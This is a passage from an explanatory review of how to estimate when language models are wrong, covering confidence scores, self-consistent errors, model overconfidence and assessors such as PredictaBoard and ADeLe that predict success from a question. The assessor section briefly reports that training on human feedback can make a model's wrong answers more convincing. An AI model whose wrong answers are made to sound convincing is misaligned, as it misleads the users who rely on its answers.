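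- d measures distance on a scale from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of held-out examples that lie farther from the training data than the new input does.

Suppose the raw outputs are 2 for positive and 0 for negative. Softmax gives a confidence of 0.88 regardless of where the input lies. With d = 0.5, the new formula gives 52/(52 + 1) = 0.98 for an input with 50 matching neighbours and 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80 for one with two. If the input is farther from the training data than any held-out example, d is 0 and the confidence is 0.5 regardless of the raw outputs. The score combines the density and local-fit principles with the model's own confidence.

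The SDM estimator accepts an answer only if both this confidence and a measure based on q reach thresholds chosen on labelled source data. Schmaltz aimed for 95% accuracy in each class. On film reviews like those in the training data, the estimator accepted answers for 68% of inputs with the Phi-3.5 language model and 74% with Mixtral, and 99% of the accepted answers were correct. The table gives the results for social media posts.

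| Method | Phi-3.5: answered | Phi-3.5: accuracy | Mixtral: answered | Mixtral: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 96% | 78% | 99% | 68% |
| Bayesian last layer | 7% | 94% | 12% | 96% |
| SDM estimator | 1% | 100% | 2% | 95% |

The SDM estimator avoided the errors of softmax by declining to answer on almost every input. The Bayesian layer, which averages over many possible final layers, answered about six times as many posts with similar overall accuracy. But with Mixtral, only 79% of the posts it called negative were negative, compared with 95% for the SDM estimator. On a test of true and false statements, the SDM estimator answered 12% of the statements with Phi-3.5 and none with Mixtral.

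### Consistent mistakes

Sampling can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the original. They tested four models on trivia and science questions, and compared how well each signal separated right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from other errors. The AUROC ranges below cover all four models and both datasets.

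| Signal | Consistent mistakes | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's own verdict on whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three signals that need no training on other errors, and the worst on consistent mistakes. If a mistake is perfectly consistent, its entropy is zero, the most reassuring value possible. It can tie with a right answer but never rank below one. If 90% of the right answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is half of 0.9, or 0.45. (The few values above 0.5 may come from scoring with fresh samples.)

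Models learn common misconceptions from human writing and repeat them with little variation. Semantic entropy can miss these errors because it measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92.

The most promising remedy, in the last row of Tan and colleagues' table, was to give the answer to a second language model, train a probe on that model's activations, and average its score with that of the original model's probe. This works because different models tend to make different consistent mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent mistake. In one test with a much larger second model, the best weight for the original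 model's probe was zero, so the score came entirely from the second model's probe.

### Whether more capable models give better warnings

The claim that language models can assess their own knowledge dates from 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions and could judge their own answers fairly well. Later results have been mixed, varying by task, subject and model, according to the chapter on self-monitoring in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

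In ConfidenceBench, the larger model of each generation had the better Brier score in every family. But a model's Brier score improves with accuracy even if the model states the same confidence for every answer. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% scores 0.21, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.09. Comparisons of how well models' confidence ranks their answers have a similar problem. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) warns that a difference between two models may only reflect how good they are at the task.

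Models have become better at avoiding wrong answers to factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores a model by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, on a version from which the testers have removed the easiest questions. It gets 79% of the questions right, so it gets about 12% wrong and gives no full answer to the other 9%.

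Most of that progress could come from knowing more facts. When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time (12 of 21). Earlier figures from Artificial Analysis imply about 24 of 33 for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, so this rate has improved too. Gemini 4 Carbon has a much lower rate, 4%, but a model with only 1.7 billion parameters has 8%, and one with a billion had 1% on the earlier leaderboard. A model that declined every question would have 0%, so a low rate can reflect general caution as well as good judgement about which answers are wrong.

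Research mathematics is a much harder test. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance on each before trying. On the 87 valid problems, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Selecting problems with high estimates also selects overestimates, so some overconfidence was likely from the design alone, but the gap is very large.

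The estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUROC would typically vary by about 0.1 by chance, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the solved problems were closely related.

Tan and colleagues give the clearest reason to doubt that more capable models' errors are easier to detect. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made about as many consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. These are errors where the model repeats the same wrong answer when asked again. Other errors became much rarer as size increased. Those models are now old, and the pattern may not hold for the latest ones. If it does, repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow. Suppose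 a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 consistent ones per 100 questions, and a large model makes 10 of each. Repeated sampling could expose at most 75% of the small model's errors and 50% of the large model's.

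## Predicting from the question whether a language model will succeed

An assessor is a second model trained on a language model's graded answers. It can estimate the language model's chance of success from the question alone, whereas token probabilities, repeated sampling and probes on an answer all require the language model to attempt the question first. Building an assessor doesn't require access to the language model's weights or token probabilities, so assessors also work for closed commercial models.

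A user who has an estimate before running the model can skip a question, send it to a stronger model or ask a person instead. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early experiment in which small language models predicted a larger one's failures on some tasks, almost halving the larger model's errors and computing costs. They also see a safety advantage in predicting from the question alone. Training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, but those answers can't mislead an assessor that doesn't use them.

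People are bad at making these predictions themselves. In an online challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, people did only marginally better than guessing at predicting when GPT-4 would be right. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite evidence that people expect too much of a model after seeing some of its earlier answers, especially with larger models and high stakes. They cite further evidence that people's predictions become less reliable as models become more capable. Prediction is hard partly because a model can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one in the same subject, which people wouldn't expect of a competent person.

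### The predictably valid region

PredictaBoard, a benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, scores a language model and an assessor as a pair. If it scored only the assessor, a model that always fails would rank first, because its results are perfectly predictable. For each pair, an accuracy–rejection curve shows how the model's accuracy on the accepted questions changes as the assessor rejects more questions. The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions the assessor can accept while the model's error rate on them stays within a chosen limit.

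Suppose the confidences in the table of ten invented predictions were an assessor's estimates. Rejecting the four questions with the lowest estimates leaves six with one error, an error rate of 17%, so the region for an error limit of 20% covers 60% of the questions. For a limit of 10%, it covers only 20%, because the model gets the third question wrong despite its high estimate.

The baseline assessors in PredictaBoard turn the text of a question into numbers in one of four ways and feed them to one of three standard classifiers. Combining each assessor with each of 41 language models gives 492 pairs. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and tested them on another part. Most pairs scored close to chance, some slightly below it, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best language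 model was right 75% of the time, so the best pairs could still accept a sizable share of the questions at an error limit of 20%. That share shrank drastically at 10%, and at limits stricter than 5% it was close to zero for every assessor.

They then applied the same assessors, without retraining, to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The predictably valid regions were smaller and the estimates less well calibrated. The best pairs were also different ones, so results on familiar questions were a poor guide to which pair to use on new ones. (Part of the decline in the regions may come from the language models. GPT-4o, the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro, had no results for BIG-Bench Hard.)

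One of the best assessors may have based its estimates mainly on the length and subject of each question, since its mistakes fit that pattern. Among the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, those with the highest estimates were short and often looked straightforward. Among the questions it got right, those with the lowest estimates were very long, and many were about law or engineering. For example, the assessor gave GPT-4o a 35% chance on a question about a Detroit shopkeeper who took money from his shop to Canada, and GPT-4o answered correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the estimates reasonable and attribute the mistakes to GPT-4o's erratic performance.

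### Scoring what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method that gives the assessor a description of what a question requires instead of the question's text. ADeLe has 18 rubrics, each scoring one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or online, and volume, which grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer.

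Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* under the same title. Its supplement gives the levels for a medical question about a 58-year-old man.

| Level | Demands of the medical question |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
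| 1 | Verbal expression, recognising the limits of one's knowledge |
| 0 | Learning and abstraction, modelling other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

Each level corresponds to a group ten times larger than the one before. At level 2, a group of 100 people has a more than 95% chance of including someone who can answer correctly. At level 4, the group needs 10,000 people to reach that chance.

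The question goes through the pipeline in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the question with each rubric, which describes every level and gives three example questions for it, and assigns the 18 levels.
2. The method adds the question's unguessability, the percentage chance that a naive guess is wrong. It is 75 for a question with four options and 100 for a good open-ended one.
3. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, receives these 19 numbers. Each tree sorts the question into a group by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for applied-science knowledge is above 4. If the language model got 30% of the training questions in that group right, the tree's estimate is 0.30.
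4. The average over all the trees is the estimated probability of success.

Each language model needs its own forest, because one model can fail at demands that another meets. Training a forest takes about four seconds on a laptop processor once the levels and graded answers are available.

The levels also help explain a model's failures. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural-science knowledge is 4.3, slightly above the medical question's demand of 4. If its ability in applied sciences were only 3, a lack of medical knowledge would be the likely reason for a wrong answer.

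GPT-4o's scoring is imperfect but fairly consistent. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, its levels agreed with the consensus of five people at 0.86 on average. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the options of 200 multiple-choice questions, the new levels agreed with the old ones at 0.92. There were some odd exceptions, such as a question about the results of fertilisation that GPT-4o rated 4 for knowledge of applied sciences and the people rated 0.

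### Familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks

In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, with 15 language models. The models' accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84% for OpenAI's o1. For the easiest test, the researchers trained the assessors on other questions from the same tasks. They then withheld whole tasks from training, and finally whole benchmarks.

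They compared the demand-based forest with two assessors that use the question's text. One is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to predict success (the fine-tuning took 300 GPU hours per language model). The other is a random forest that takes the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The averages in the table give more weight to the more accurate language models.

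| Assessor | Familiar tasks: AUROC | ECE | New tasks: AUROC | ECE | New benchmarks: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.747 | 0.037 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 | 0.692 | 0.121 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 | 0.480 | 0.114 |

The *Nature* version has nearly the same averages for demand levels: 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747. (Two captions in its supplement appear to swap the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks.)

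On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranks questions as well as the demand levels do, but its estimates are less well calibrated. A gap in ranking accuracy appears only as the questions become less familiar. On new benchmarks, the word embeddings do worse than guessing on average, with an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o.

An AUROC this far below 0.5 may be partly due to the design of the test. Suppose there are only two benchmarks, with 100 questions each, and the language model gets 90% of one and 30% of the other right. An assessor that learns only the average success rate will predict 30% on the easy benchmark, because it was trained on the hard one, and 90% on the hard benchmark, because it was trained on the easy one. Ranking all 200 questions together gives an AUROC of 0.19. With 20 benchmarks, the average success rates in the training data differ much less, so a little useful information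 from the word embeddings would outweigh this effect, but they may have contained too little.

The drop in AUROC makes a substantial difference to a user. If the estimates for right answers and for wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, refusing the fifth of questions with the lowest estimates would lower o1's error rate from 16% to about 8% on familiar tasks, but only to about 12% on new benchmarks. The low calibration error on new benchmarks is an average, so overestimates on one benchmark can cancel underestimates on another.

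Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is close to the two models' AUROCs on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, but AUROC measures ranking, not the share of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.82.

### Why demand levels transfer better than text

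A new benchmark can be a concept shift for an assessor that reads text. Suppose that nearly every training question with an integral is an olympiad problem that the language model fails. If a new benchmark contains integrals from school exercises, the assessor will predict failure, although the model succeeds on them. The rubrics might give the olympiad problems level 5 for quantitative reasoning and the school exercises level 2. The new benchmark then has a different mix of levels, but the chance of success at any given combination of levels should change much less. To the extent that this holds, the rubrics turn a concept shift into a covariate shift, which is easier to handle.

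One comparison in the *Nature* supplement tests this idea by using Llama 3.1 8B in both roles. When it applied the rubrics in place of GPT-4o, the forest's AUROC was 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did better on familiar tasks, at 0.84, but slightly worse on new benchmarks, at 0.69. The difference in calibration on new benchmarks was larger, with an error of 0.04 for the forest and 0.12 for the fine-tuned model.

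The task may not require all 18 rubrics. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and gave the forest only that rating. The forest's AUROC was then 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on both new tasks and new benchmarks, so it ranked questions from new benchmarks slightly better than the fine-tuned model did. Much of what transfers seems to be information about general difficulty. Using all 18 rubrics raises AUROC by about 0.05 on new benchmarks and 0.11 on new tasks, and roughly halves the calibration error.

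Six of the 19 numbers did nearly as well as the full set on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.742. They included unguessability, logical reasoning, and the demand to recognise the limits of one's knowledge. Atypicality, volume and unguessability, which describe a question's form more than its content, reached 0.74 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new benchmarks when used without the others.

GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, even when DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1 8B assigned the levels instead of GPT-4o itself.

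### Why reasoning models were harder to predict

The assessors' performance dropped most on new benchmarks when they predicted whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would succeed. The table compares three reasoning models with three ordinary models. The last column shows the single difficulty rating.

| Language model | Accuracy | Demand levels, familiar tasks | Demand levels, new benchmarks | Difficulty rating, new benchmarks |
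|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 65% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B (reasoning) | 75% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B (reasoning) | 56% | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Zhou and colleagues think the main cause is a lack of suitable training data. Many benchmarks have demands that hardly overlap with those of other benchmarks, so withholding one leaves a gap in the training data. There were also too few very hard questions. The best models solved a good share of the questions at level 5, so the assessor had little evidence of the difficulty at which they usually fail.

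A shortage of hard questions could plausibly explain the result for o1, but not for the small DeepSeek model. That model failed 44% of the questions, more than Llama 3.2 90B did, yet its assessor lost more than twice as much as Llama's.

Uneven abilities may be another reason. The distilled models learned to reason from a larger model's output but have much less knowledge than large models do, so their chances of success can differ greatly between a hard logic puzzle and an obscure fact of the same general difficulty. The assessor has to learn how each demand affects the model, and a new benchmark may combine the demands in a way that was absent from the assessor's training data. Consistent with this, a simple linear model given the same 19 numbers had an AUROC of 0.81 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o but only 0.63 for the 32B DeepSeek model.

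### The assessor faces distribution shift too

An assessor is a trained model whose source domain is the graded questions and whose target domain is the questions users ask, so its estimates can fail for the same reasons as the answers whose correctness it predicts. Zhou and colleagues expect that training an assessor on questions that cover more combinations of demands would make it perform as well on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, but they haven't tested this.

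Better coverage would not help if the language model changes, because questions with the same demands then have a different chance of success. This is a concept shift for the assessor. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right and o1 got 84%. If OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with o1 without telling users, a well-calibrated assessor for GPT-4o would have underestimated o1's chance of success by 13 percentage points on average. Giving a model a search tool could have a similar effect on questions that mainly demand knowledge.

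Retraining the assessor for a new language model requires running that model on the graded questions. Zhou and colleagues offer a smaller set of 6,179 questions that gives nearly the same ability profiles, though they recommend the full set for final results.

Even an unchanged model can succeed on one question and fail on another with the same demand levels. Rewording a question can change the model's answer without changing the question's demands, and reasoning models usually answer with some randomness, so they may get a question right once and wrong the next time. Lucky guesses and grading mistakes add more noise. An assessor given only the demand levels cannot predict these differences.

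The strongest of the 15 models, o1, is also well behind today's models. In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the preprint, and they call for new versions of the method. By their counts, only 51 of the 16,108 questions reach level 5 in quantitative reasoning. A current model would probably solve most of the questions in the set, leaving few failures to learn from.

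Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales with a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10 and above, for questions that reach the top of the current scales. To apply these rubrics, a language model would have to judge the difficulty of problems that few people can solve. It may do this poorly, since GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was overconfident about open conjectures in geometry.

The current rubrics cover only text, and the benchmarks contain little of the interaction and adjustment that agents need. A better-known approach for agents is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR introduced a few weeks after the ADeLe preprint. Like the volume rubric, it describes a task by how long a skilled person would take. The ADeLe Team argue that a single dimension explains and predicts too little.

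Grading a few dozen randomly chosen answers to new questions would show whether an assessor's estimates are far too high or too low overall. Checking how well it ranks questions by the model's chance of success takes more graded answers, because a language model that is right 95% of the time makes only about ten errors in 200.
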